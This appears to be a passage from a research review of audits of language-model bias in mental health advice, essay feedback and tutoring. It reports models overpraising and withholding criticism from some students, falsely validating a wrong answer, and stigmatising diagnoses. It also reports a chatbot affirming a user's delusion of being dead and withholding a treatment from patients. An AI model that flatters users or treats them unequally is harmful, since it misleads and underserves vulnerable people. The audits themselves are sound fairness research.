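Models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to recommend no further tests for low-income patients. These differences were small, but they show why counting recommendations can't measure service quality. Low-income patients in these studies might get fewer scans and more psychiatric referrals than their symptoms justify.

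### Stigma towards a diagnosis

Models can also treat people worse because of a mental illness. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) adapted a survey that measures stigma among the American public. They wrote 72 descriptions of a person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles, varying the person's race, gender and education. For each description, they asked each model 14 questions, such as whether it would be willing to work closely with the person or live next door to them. Every model also received a system prompt, based on professional guidelines for therapists, that included an instruction not to stigmatise.

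Overall, GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 75% of the time. For alcohol dependence, the figures were 43% and 79%. All five models refused every time to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family. Four of the five were significantly more negative about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than about depression, and none gave stigmatising answers about people with everyday troubles.

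A chatbot has no neighbours or family, so these answers may only imitate what people say in surveys. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may not predict how a model behaves in conversation. In their other experiment, which comes closer to conversation, they sent models ten messages that a person with a serious symptom might write and checked whether the replies were appropriate. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while no model reached 80% overall. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 45% on messages that expressed delusions. When a user said they knew they were dead, Noni, a bot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, referred sympathetically to the user's feelings "after passing away".

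Stigma towards a diagnosis differs from bias towards a social group. A diagnosis is often relevant to the advice, while race rarely is, so a good reply to someone with schizophrenia should sometimes differ from a reply to someone with depression. Moore and colleagues reviewed ten guidelines for therapists and listed "don't stigmatize" and "treat clients equally" as separate requirements. Their main results compare diagnoses and don't show whether the models judged a Black man with schizophrenia more harshly than a White man with the same condition.

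The two problems can still combine. Black Americans are about 2.4 times as likely as White Americans to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, according to Lutton, possibly because of racism in the system. A chatbot that ignored race but treated everyone with schizophrenia badly would therefore serve Black users worse on average. A paired test that changed only the user's race would not detect this disparity.

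People with schizophrenia also face discrimination, so they count as marginalised users under most definitions, but few audits treat them that way. For instance, Goel and colleagues tested disability by adding the words "I'm disabled", which would hardly suggest schizophrenia.

### Help for people at risk of suicide

The evidence for unequal treatment is weakest in the most dangerous situations. Goel and colleagues' November 2026 audit, which added one sentence about identity to real posts, also measured how six models handled suicide risk. A judge model recorded whether each reply recognised the risk and whether it refused to help. Refusals included replies that only referred the writer to someone else or offered generic reassurance. The researchers also searched the replies for crisis resources such as the 988 lifeline.

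Each model's rates of recognising risk and of providing a crisis resource differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority writers. No model refused marginalised writers more often. The researchers also checked replies for 29 possible faults, such as inattention or inaccurate information. The share of replies with at least one fault differed by at most 2.4 points between the two groups, except for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the self-harm posts, where it was 14% for marginalised writers and 11% for majority ones.

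The choice of model mattered far more than the identity a user disclosed. Phi-4 mini recognised the suicide risk in 50% of its replies and Gemini in 96 to 98%. Out of 1,000 suicidal people, Gemini would recognise the danger for over 450 more than Phi-4 mini would, while changing the identity they disclosed would alter the result for fewer than 20.

Goel and colleagues suggest that gaps in safety behaviour may have narrowed as models and their safety training improved. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of their six models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024 and also treated the groups alike. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the nine models in Omar and colleagues' study, where its recommendations for mental health assessment varied with identity by 8.7% on average. The difference in task is probably part of the reason. An explicit statement of suicidal intent needs little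 interpretation, whereas a model deciding whether a patient with back pain needs a psychiatric assessment must rely almost entirely on the patient's description.

The averages across nine marginalised identities could hide a problem that affects one of them, although Goel and colleagues saw no consistent pattern in the separate results. Searching replies for a helpline's name also can't show whether the person could safely use it. An undocumented immigrant may be afraid to call the emergency services, for example, but a reply suggesting them would still count as providing a resource.

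Chatbots also need to respond well once they recognise a crisis. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set criteria for a good reply to each. With the criteria weighted by importance, the best model met 88.4% of them, the median model 71.4% and the weakest 41.2%.

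Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one recommended resource or safety step in 35.3% of conversations. Most of those conversations still offered some route to human help, but 5.5% never did. The models did worse in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%). Goel and colleagues examined only single replies, so a difference between groups could still develop later in a conversation. Rein and colleagues did not compare users by race, sexuality or similar identities.

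### The same case from a doctor, a relative or the patient

Models change their clinical advice depending on who seems to be asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited 41 models with 19 psychiatric cases, each written as if by a clinician, a family member or the patient. After each case, they asked either an open question about what the model would recommend or a narrower one about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. The models gave 35,055 answers.

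The clearest example is lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. The table shows how often the models recommended it.

| Who asked | Open question | Question about medication |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
| Family member | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

Twenty-five of the 41 models recommended the drug every time a clinician asked the open question and never when a patient did. The models evidently had the information, since most of them gave it to patients who asked specifically about medication, but a patient has to know that a drug might help before asking about one.

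Some of this difference is sensible. Patients can't prescribe the drug to themselves, and answers that mentioned it to patients and relatives usually referred them to a prescriber and rarely gave a dose. Across all the cases, 95% of answers to patients and relatives advised consulting a professional, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Leaving out the only approved drug is harder to justify as tailoring the answer to the reader, because a patient could ask a doctor about it.

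Being a patient doesn't make someone marginalised, so the audit is not direct evidence of bias against a social group. It could still be relevant to such bias because the three versions also differed in style. The clinician's version used medical shorthand and named the diagnosis, while the patient's had misspellings, missing apostrophes and run-on sentences. Flathers and colleagues kept each style constant across all 19 cases. This makes the roles easy to compare, but the audit can't separate the effect of being a patient from the effect of writing like one.

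If the writing style is responsible, people with less education or less fluent English could hear about fewer treatments than a patient who writes like a doctor. A simple test would have the patient write in polished English and the clinician in hurried, misspelled notes, then check whether the recommendations depend on the role or the style.

### Other languages and dialects

Researchers have given much less attention to users who write in another language or dialect. The crisis and distress posts in Goel and colleagues' audit and the conversations in *DistressBench* are all in English. As recently as February 2026, *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) described itself as the first multilingual evaluation of leading models on mental health datasets. It covers how well models handle such data after machine translation, a cheaper alternative to collecting new examples in each language.

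In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (September 2026), researchers trained Arabic and English models to identify high-risk callers from transcripts. The calls were in Levantine Arabic, the everyday Arabic of countries such as Lebanon and Syria. The best English model scored 85.0 out of 100 and the best Arabic one 81.2. The gap is modest, and these models sorted calls to assist the helpline's operators, so the result is weak evidence of what a chatbot would write to an Arabic speaker in crisis.

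No 2026 study seems to have tested whether chatbots give worse crisis help to people who write in African American English or another nonstandard dialect. This gap is notable because Hofmann and colleagues found their strongest evidence of prejudice when dialect was the only clue to race, while Goel and colleagues' reassuring results all come from cases where the writer stated their identity outright.

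### Which differences appear in recent models

It is well established that models from 2026 respond differently depending on the user's role. Flathers and colleagues tested 41 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and much older systems, and only four reliably told clinicians, relatives and patients alike about lisdexamfetamine. Identity attribution also persists in both Gemini 3.8 Flash and ChatGPT 5.3.

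Poor handling of delusions also persists. Rein and colleagues' release includes 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite behave badly. The model reinforced psychotic beliefs in ten of them. Ordinary users don't usually apply that much pressure, so the results show that the fault can still occur but don't measure how common it is.

The evidence of inferior treatment for Black psychiatric patients and of stigma in survey answers comes from models available by mid-2025. The extra psychiatric referrals are well documented in models from that period or earlier, but may or may not occur in current ones. Omar and colleagues ran the models for the first version of their paper in September 2024, so all of them are now at least two years old. Repeating the back pain case on a late-2026 model, with and without the patient's sexuality stated, would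 take an afternoon.

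## Praise and criticism in feedback on student writing

A student who hands in a weak essay needs to hear what is weak about it, so kind feedback can help less than blunt feedback. *Positive feedback bias* means giving more praise for the same work because of the student's presumed group. *Feedback withholding* means leaving out substantive criticism for the same reason. The two often occur together, though a reader could praise two students equally and point out the same flaw to only one of them. Psychologists found both in people long before schools had language models.

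### How people soften their comments

In *Feedback to minorities*, Harber (1998) had White undergraduates comment on essays that they believed fellow students had written. They were less critical when they thought the writer was Black. Harber had predicted that this leniency would affect opinions about an essay's content more than judgements on objective matters such as punctuation. Whether an argument is persuasive is a matter of opinion, and telling a writer that it isn't is more awkward than pointing out a missing apostrophe.

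Harber later led a study of practising teachers, *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias*. According to Rutgers University's *Are Educators Showing a “Positive Bias“ to Minority Students*, it involved 113 White teachers from two school districts around New York. Each teacher commented on the same poorly written essay, having been led to believe that the student who wrote it was Black, Latino or White. Teachers went easier on the Black student only if they had little support from colleagues and administrators, but they went easier on the Latino student regardless of support.

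Education Week (2012) reported that the researchers thought the teachers were overcompensating to avoid looking biased. Nishen and Kessels (2022) suggest a similar explanation, and add that teachers may make their feedback to any student more positive than their private judgement, partly to motivate the student.

A language model has no reputation to protect, so if it shows the same pattern, it presumably learned it from text by people who had one to protect. Tan gave roughly this explanation to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, saying that the models are "picking up on the biases that humans exhibit".

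### Why a kinder comment can teach less

Students mostly revise what the comments point to. The invented student whose lunch-break essay received praise and a comma correction would have good reason to think his argument was fine. Tanya Baker, who runs the National Writing Project, a US nonprofit, told the Hechinger Report she was worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

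There is also a good case for warmth. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) quotes Larry Berger, head of the curriculum company Amplify, as saying that a student sharing even two paragraphs about photosynthesis is also asking "Am I good at writing?" Tan and colleagues cite research suggesting that students can become discouraged when feedback implies that they can't improve. Praise may therefore make criticism easier to act on. It becomes a problem when it replaces the criticism, and measuring tone alone can't show whether it has.

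### The same essays with twelve labels

Tan and colleagues tested whether language models soften their comments in the same way. They used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders, who are usually 13 or 14. Half were letters to a principal about whether community service should be compulsory, and the rest drew on an article to argue that a face-shaped hill on Mars is a natural landform.

Each of four models released by the end of 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) commented on every essay 13 times, once with no information about the student and once with each of 12 added sentences about the student. This produced 31,200 sets of comments. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian students with White ones, girls with boys, students below the school's academic standards with those above them, and unmotivated students with motivated ones. They also compared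 students with an English language learner or learning disability designation with students who had no label.

To find the differences, they adapted a method that Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, had used to detect stereotypes in models' descriptions of imaginary people. It works on the vocabulary of the comments:

1. Put all the comments written with one label in one pile, and the comments on the same essays with the comparison label in another.
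2. For each word, calculate the odds of finding it in each pile, and take the logarithm of the ratio between the two. This is the *log-odds ratio*.
3. Divide the result by its standard error, which gives a z-score. A large z-score means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.
4. Keep words that occur at least 30 times and have a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96.
5. Remove common function words and words from the essay topics. From the words that stand out in more than one model, merge near-synonyms and keep the 20 with the highest scores.

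If a word occurs *y*₁ times among the *n*₁ words in the first pile and *y*₂ times among the *n*₂ words in the second, the basic calculation is

log-odds ratio = ln[y₁ / (n₁ − y₁)] − ln[y₂ / (n₂ − y₂)]

z ≈ log-odds ratio / √(1/y₁ + 1/y₂)

Suppose "evidence" occurs 300 times in 50,000 words of comments to Black students and 500 times in 50,000 words of comments to White students. The log-odds ratio is about −0.51 and the z-score about −7, so the word is clearly less common in comments to Black students. If it occurred only three times and five times, the log-odds ratio would be almost the same, but the z-score would be −0.7, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The full method also adds an amount to each count based on how common the word is in both sets of comments combined, which stops rare words from producing extreme ratios.

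### What the students would have read

The table gives a comment a model wrote with each label and some words that were more common with that label. The words for White students are those that were less common for Black, Hispanic and Asian students alike.

| Label | Part of a comment | More common words |
|---|---|---|
| Black | "Your personal story is powerful!" | great, excellent, powerful, systemic |
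| Hispanic | "Remember to use standard English spelling and grammar to convey your argument effectively." | English, verb, family, cultural |
| Asian | Capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail" | respect, academic, polished, culture |
| White | "Focus on presenting factual evidence to support your claim instead of personal opinion." | evidence, claim, specific, support |
| Female | "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" | love, wonderful, empathy, feel |
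| Male | "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim." | specific, explain, data, support |
| English learner | "The correct spelling is 'technology'." | spelling, apostrophe, tense, mistake |
| Learning disability | "try splitting this sentence into shorter ones" | easier, shorter, simpler, let's |

The researchers chose comments that contained the distinctive words, so the contrasts are sharper than in a random selection. Some of the comments are still strange. For example, GPT-3.5 advised a girl to explain how community service could benefit "girls like us", as if the model were also a girl.

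Tan and colleagues conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. The word lists support this well for Black students, who received feedback with "great" and "excellent" more often and "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" less often. But the list for Hispanic students has hardly any open praise. Words about language became more common in their feedback, while "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" became less common. The models seem to have treated Hispanic students partly as English learners, although the prompt contained no information about their English.

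The results for unmotivated students complicate the idea that warmer feedback has less substance. Sparks reports that these students got more basic corrections, but the word list suggests otherwise. "Great", "love" and "let's" became more common, and so did "why", "specific", "explain" and "convincing", while "grammatical" and "correct" became less common. One comment began with praise and then gave friendly, useful advice: "Let's try to use evidence from the article to support this point."

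### How large the shifts are

Tan and colleagues measured how strongly a label affected the comments by calculating what percentage of the words came from that label's list of 20. They left out function words and topic words, and adjusted for essay quality and the real student's background. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Word list | Share with no label | Change with that label | Change with the comparison label |
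|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 | +0.3 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 | +0.3 (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 (male) |
| English learner | 4.9% | +3.8 | – |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 | – |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | +2.4 | −4.3 (high achievement) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |

The increase is 180% for Black students and 78% for English learners. The first figure is larger because the words on the list for Black students were rare to begin with. Their share rose from about one in every 100 words counted to about three. Labelling the student White also raised the share slightly, so any mention of race prompted some of this language. The difference between the Black and White labels, about 1.5 percentage points, is therefore the fairer measure of the effect of being labelled Black. There is no such comparison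 for English learners or students with learning disabilities, so part of the shift for them could come from having any label at all.

When students had no label, the comments were closer to those for low achievers than to those for high achievers. Tan told the Hechinger Report that this default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Students the model has no information about may therefore also receive less encouraging feedback than those whose records show they exceed the standards.

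The measure is biased because the researchers chose the 20 words for being more common in comments written with the label, then counted them in the same comments. Even if the labels had no effect, some words would be more common in one set of comments by chance, and counting those words would show an increase. A cleaner test would be to choose the words from comments on half of the essays and count them in comments on the other half. Cheng and colleagues did something similar to check their own method, training a classifier on 80% of their texts and testing it on the rest.

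Chance probably doesn't explain a share that nearly triples, especially since each word had to stand out in more than one model. The gender result is the most likely to be due to chance, since the female label raised the share by less than a tenth. The word lists for race and gender also depended on the assignment. When the researchers analyzed the community service and Mars essays separately, only 24 to 38% of the top words for these labels matched, compared with 63 to 72% for the other labels. Many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, but another assignment could still produce rather different lists.

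Word counts also don't measure how many useful suggestions each student received. A compliment could include the word "evidence", and a model could ask for proof without using it. Nobody counted the substantive criticisms in each set of comments, and no student revised an essay using the feedback. The study is good evidence that labels changed the content and tone of feedback from these four models, but it provides only indirect evidence that students would have learned less.

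Names had much weaker and less consistent effects than labels, and the results were often noisy. When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, Black names led to somewhat more words from the list for Black students. Names that were not White or not male slightly increased the words associated with learning disabilities and low motivation. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) similarly found that models' descriptions of imaginary people were less often stereotyped when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the group. Bias is probably less of a concern when a teacher pastes in an essay with a first name at the top than when a school's software attaches the student's record.

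### When a label justifies different feedback

Tan and colleagues accept feedback that adapts to the student if the tool's maker states how it adapts and can be held accountable for it. Deciding which changes a given label justifies is difficult.

The label "learning disability" covers students who read slowly, struggle to spell or lose track of a long argument, so it is a poor guide to what a particular student needs. Some of these students would find comments in short, plain sentences easier to use. But the models also told them to make their own writing shorter and simpler, which changes the goal of the essay. A student who reads slowly may still be able to write complicated sentences. The label alone probably justifies, at most, a clearer explanation of the same criticism.

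The English learner label is more informative, because such a student may well want help with verb tenses. But the essay was identical with and without the label, so it had the same mistakes and weak arguments. Extra grammar help would be reasonable if the comments on reasoning stayed, but "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" all became less common in the feedback.

Race is the weakest reason to change feedback, since it gives no information about how well someone writes. The best argument for doing so is culturally responsive teaching, in which teachers draw on students' identities and experiences to engage them. Inviting a student to use their own experience could suit a letter about community service, but it suits the Mars essay much less, because that task was to use facts from an article. Yet GPT-3.5 told a student labelled Hispanic that "your perspective and cultural background may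 shape how you view this discovery."

Teachers can also replace a label with a description of the work. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving it background about individual students. She might tell it that a student usually writes one to three sentences and that the goal is four or five. She would never use motivation to judge writing, because motivation can change with the topic. With her description, the model can adjust its advice without having to infer what a label implies.

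### Earlier tests with school types and music

People sometimes cite an earlier experiment by Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024) as evidence that ChatGPT is more authoritative with minority students, but its main result concerns scores. According to Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, the researchers gave ChatGPT the same piece of writing with different descriptions of the student. Stating a race raised the score compared with giving no description, but the scores for Black and White students did not differ significantly. Gaps appeared when the description only hinted at race or class. Students at an "inner-city public school" got lower scores than students at an "elite private school".

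The evidence on tone is less clear. Warr told New Mexico State University's *AI in education* that, when the prompt stated a student's race, ChatGPT used "less confident language and more analytical language" with White students. This implies that it sounded more assured with other students, which fits the description "authoritative". Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) summarise Warr's work similarly in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, writing that privileged students got more open-ended encouragement and marginalised students got more instructions. School type is also a poor stand-in for race, because it suggests wealth and academic selection too.

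Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *Gen AI is Racist. Period*, sent five models a short passage about preparing to study, changing only whether the student listened to rap or classical music. Each model marked each version 50 times. All five scored the classical version higher, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4 Turbo, at 1.7 points out of 100. Claude 3 Opus wrote its comments to the classical listener at a reading level almost a school grade higher.

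Readers objected that the models might be responding to the many online claims about classical music and intelligence, and not to race. *Racist or just biased?* (Warr, Mishra and Oster, 2024) reports that the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced classical music with country music, which is also associated with White Americans. Three of the five models now gave the rap listener the slightly higher score. The researchers still think that racial history helps explain classical music's prestige, and they may be right, but the experiment no longer shows that the models penalised a student for seeming Black.

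### Newer models

The four models Tan and colleagues tested are now old, and Sparks points out that the study did not include systems such as Claude Opus 4.8. Du and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only for gender bias. They used 600 student essays and told each model that the writer was John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. They converted the comments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how far apart the lists were.

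The comments differed significantly by gender in three of the six models. The effect was large for Llama 3 8B (a Cohen's d of 1.19, where 0.8 counts as large), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.62) and small for GPT-5 mini (0.20). Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no significant difference. This suggests that stronger models may react less to a stated gender, although Warr said that GPT-4o showed more bias than its predecessors. The design changes the name, the pronoun and the type of school together, so it can't separate their effects.

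Distance measures only whether comments differ, so the researchers also read a small sample of the comments that differed most clearly. They report that GPT-4o mini gave boys more choice ("you could") and girls more orders ("avoid"). The overall difference was less striking, with the model scoring 28.0 for boys and 27.1 for girls on language that supports a student's independence. Both scores were higher than the 25.5 for Alex, the neutral group.

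Du and colleagues also swapped gendered words inside the essays. Changing male words to female ones altered the comments from all six models, while the reverse change had no clear effect. They call this implicit gender bias. But the swaps often had nothing to do with the writer. They changed the people in the essay, for instance turning "Seagoing Cowboys" into "Seagoing Cowgirls", and feedback can reasonably differ when the story does.

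No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of race, language and disability labels on a model released in 2026, or on a feedback product as schools use it. A product's instructions could reduce or increase the differences. Most companies don't disclose those instructions, as Tan and colleagues note, so outsiders would have to test the finished tool.

### Behaviour plans from teacher assistants

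Common Sense Media (2025) tested finished tools on a task other than writing feedback. In August 2025 it assessed four AI assistants for teachers (Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool) and rated the category a moderate risk overall. The tests included behaviour intervention plans, which set out how a school will respond to a student who is, for example, disruptive in class.

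The testers gave Gemini and MagicSchool the same prompts with different student names, according to Education Week (2025). Over many tests, the plans for Annie tended to suggest ways to calm a situation down, while those for Lakeesha tended to suggest "immediate" responses. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes the plans for students with Black-sounding names as more punitive. The essay study found the opposite pattern, with more praise for essays labelled as written by Black students. A model could plausibly do both, since a stereotype about students' behaviour need not match how gently the model comments on their schoolwork.

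The companies said they could not reproduce the findings, according to a summary of the story by Privacy International, a campaign group. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* gives no figures for the name tests, so readers can't tell how often the plans differed or how much they varied when the name stayed the same. Regardless of the racial finding, it advises teachers against using AI to write behaviour plans at all, because a good plan draws on many sources over a long period and the assistants work from limited information.

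## Unequal tutoring and school counselling

A tutor has to decide how to respond each time the student says something, whereas comments on an essay arrive all at once. Small differences in treatment can therefore add up over a tutoring conversation. If a tutor gives one student the answer in its second turn, that student has nothing left to work out, however friendly the rest of the conversation is.

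### What a tutor does at each turn

Suppose a 14-year-old has to find the price of a $40 shirt at 25% off and answers $15. The tutor first has to identify that she subtracted 25 dollars instead of 25 per cent. It has to tell her that $15 is wrong, and it should give her a specific next step, such as working out 25% of $40 in dollars, without revealing the answer. A flat "No, that's wrong" may put her off, while "Great job!" would leave her thinking she had solved the problem. The tutor can encourage her truthfully by saying, "You're right that something has to come off the $40."

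Only the wording of the correction is part of the tutor's emotional response. The tutor's other choices affect how much the student learns, so a tutor could be equally kind to two students and still teach one of them less.

### Five tutors and one simulated student

In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether these choices change with the student's background. They collected 907 maths questions and 500 each in physics and chemistry, and had five language models tutor the same simulated student. The student was also a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, told to act struggling and unmotivated, make frequent mistakes and often ask for the answer.

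The tutors were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, TutorRL 7B (a version of Qwen with extra training in how to teach), a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini tutored the student on only 30% of the questions because of the cost.

In the main condition, the researchers added one label to the tutor's instructions, as in "This is a Grade 9 female student taking a math class." There were nine labels:

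- female or male
- native-born or immigrant
- first language English or another language
- low-income, middle-class or high-income family

The student's own instructions never changed. Each conversation ended when the tutor gave or confirmed the answer, or after ten turns. None of the labels concerned race or disability.

Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether the tutor, in each turn, addressed the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, left the student with a real task and softened the correction. The researchers also counted turns, words and questions. Three education researchers labelled 180 turns by hand, and the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. The team had refined the scoring rules by discussing disagreements on what appear to be the same 180 turns, so agreement on new conversations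 might be lower.

The tone score has a more serious weakness. The paper describes good tone as neither discouraging nor falsely validating, but the scoring rules only separate softened corrections from blunt ones. In one chemistry conversation, a student who was asked to name a state of matter between liquid and gas guessed steam. The tutor replied, "Exactly! You're on the right track." The correct answer was a supercritical fluid, yet both the judge and the human raters scored the tone as good. A tutor that falsely praised one group of students would therefore get a better tone score with that group, and the benchmark can't detect the overpraise that Tan and colleagues found in essay feedback.

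### A worked example of the gap measure

The researchers compared two groups with the *rank-biserial correlation*, *r*. Take one measure, such as the share of corrections a tutor softened. For each question, subtract the score of the conversation with label B from the score of the conversation with label A. Rank the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. Then add up the ranks of the questions on which A scored higher, which gives W⁺, and the ranks of those on which B scored higher, which gives W⁻. The correlation is

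r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

Suppose A is "native-born", B is "immigrant", and the differences on five questions are +0.1, −0.2, +0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. Their ranks are 1 to 5, so

- W⁺ = 1 + 3 = 4
- W⁻ = 2 + 4 + 5 = 11
- r = (4 − 11) / 15 ≈ −0.47

The negative sign means that the tutor softened its corrections more for the immigrant student. Statistics How To's *Rank-Biserial Correlation* explains the calculation as one share of the ranks minus the other, here 27% minus 73%. The result is always between −1 and +1.

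*r* measures how consistently one group scores higher, but not by how much. If every difference in the example were a tenth as large, the ranks would be the same and *r* would still be −0.47. Zhao and colleagues treat an *r* of at least 0.10 in either direction as meaningful in practice.

### Where the gaps appeared

The main results are averages of |r|, the size of *r* without its sign. The five tutors' averages for tone ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 in maths, 0.10 to 0.17 in chemistry and 0.13 to 0.29 in physics. The largest gaps in maths were in how well tutors broke problems into steps (up to 0.14) and whether they left the student with a real task (up to 0.17). In physics, the average gap in addressing the student's mistake reached 0.30.

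The questions may explain part of this pattern. The researchers chose maths problems that take several steps, while many of the science questions only ask for a fact or a term, so there is less to break into steps.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that labels about first language and immigration had the largest effects, but immigration mattered about as much as family income overall. The average effect over all 15 combinations of tutor and subject is 0.12 for first language, 0.10 for immigration, 0.10 for family income and 0.08 for gender. The three highest averages across the five teaching measures come from the first-language and immigration labels, all in physics (0.28 and 0.22 for DeepSeek, and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini). Immigration's place near the top depends on a few large values for one tutor.

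They also conclude that a more capable tutor is not necessarily fairer. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest tutor, reached 0.10 in only one of its 12 combinations of subject and type of label, while Qwen did in seven. If the gaps are real, choosing a more capable model doesn't guarantee more even treatment on this measure, but five tutors are too few to establish that capability and fairness are unrelated in general.

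### Gaps that chance could produce

The average absolute value of *r* stays above zero even if the labels have no effect, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative results from cancelling out. If a tutor's scores differ on 100 questions only because its replies vary, the absolute value of *r* would average about 0.09 over many repetitions, close to the threshold for a meaningful gap. With 50 such questions, it would average about 0.13.

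The paper's tables don't give the number of questions on which scores differed. That number could be small for tone, because the score counts only turns that follow a mistake, and a tutor that softens nearly every correction gets the same score in both conversations. Maths had almost twice as many questions as physics or chemistry, so chance should produce smaller gaps there, which could explain some of the contrast in tone between the subjects. For the same reason, GPT-5 mini's gaps should look larger than those of the other tutors even if it treats students just as evenly.

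Unlike Young and Matthews in their pain audit, Zhao and colleagues ran each combination of tutor, question and label only once, so they have no measure of random variation between runs to compare the gaps with.

The average of |*r*| also doesn't show which group is worse off. The appendix gives *r* with its sign but doesn't identify group A. The table shows the tone results for first language, where a positive value means one group got more softened corrections and a negative value means the other did.

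| Tutor | Maths | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.02 | −0.17 | +0.21 |
| TutorRL 7B | +0.06 | −0.23 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | +0.06 | −0.23 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.17 |

These values average 0.12 in absolute size but −0.03 with their signs included, because the positive and negative values largely cancel out. Three tutors favoured one group in chemistry and the other in physics. The results for immigration were also split almost evenly, with eight positive values and seven negative ones. For family income, the appendix gives a single value for three income levels, so it is unclear which two levels were compared.

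The most consistent pattern is that tutors addressed one gender's mistakes less often than the other's, which happened in 12 of the 15 combinations, including all five in physics. That gender is female if the tables list the labels in the same order as the paper. But this is one of 20 patterns, one for each pairing of a teaching measure with a type of label. If the direction of every difference were random, there would be about an even chance of at least one pattern this lopsided.

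Zhao and colleagues record a fairness violation when a value's confidence interval, which should show how uncertain the value is, excludes zero. That happens for 56 of the 300 values in the appendix, while chance should produce about 15. But the intervals are oddly regular. The distance from each *r* to the end of its interval is almost exactly 0.10 plus 0.4 times the size of *r*, up to a maximum of 0.28. This holds for every tutor and subject, even though GPT-5 mini's intervals should be wider because it answered fewer questions. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, and the 56 violations are weak evidence until someone recalculates the intervals.

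*EduFair-Bench* measures teaching in much more useful detail than a readability score does. Its results are weak evidence that tutors consistently give any one group worse teaching or harsher corrections. DeepSeek's result in physics is the most worth repeating. There, *r* between the two language groups for addressing mistakes was −0.63, the largest absolute value in the appendix.

### Names and mismatched labels

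In the name-only condition, the tutor's instructions called the student Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon and gave no other information about background. The average gap in teaching was about 0.14 in physics and 0.07 in the other two subjects. Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent tutor with explicit labels, had the largest gap with names, at 0.21 when both gender and ethnicity differed. The result depended on the cue used to indicate background, as in Tonneau and colleagues' tests.

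Each group had only one name, so a gap could come from the particular name rather than the group, as it probably did with Greg Baker in the pain audit. Wei and Ji-Yoon also suggest different countries, which muddles the comparison between Asian boys and girls.

A third condition gave both the tutor and the simulated student a gender, and the two genders could differ. In 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps were larger when the genders didn't match. Qwen's average gap in maths, for instance, rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the tutor's beliefs about the student are a major source of bias.

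Another possible explanation is that the simulated student also writes differently when its instructions say it is a girl. The effects of the tutor's belief and the student's writing are added together in the matched comparison, but one is subtracted from the other in the mismatched comparison. If the two effects normally work against each other, the mismatched gap will be larger, whichever effect is stronger. The design could separate them, but the paper reports only their combined sizes. This problem doesn't affect the main condition, where the student's instructions were always the same.

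### Easier explanations for some students

Researchers studied the difficulty of a tutor's explanations before anyone measured its individual teaching moves. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) described a student to models using one of 27 labels, which covered race, gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. The models chose among existing explanations of varying difficulty in one task and wrote their own in the other. The researchers estimated the grade level of each explanation the models wrote using three readability formulas, which rely on features such as word and sentence length.

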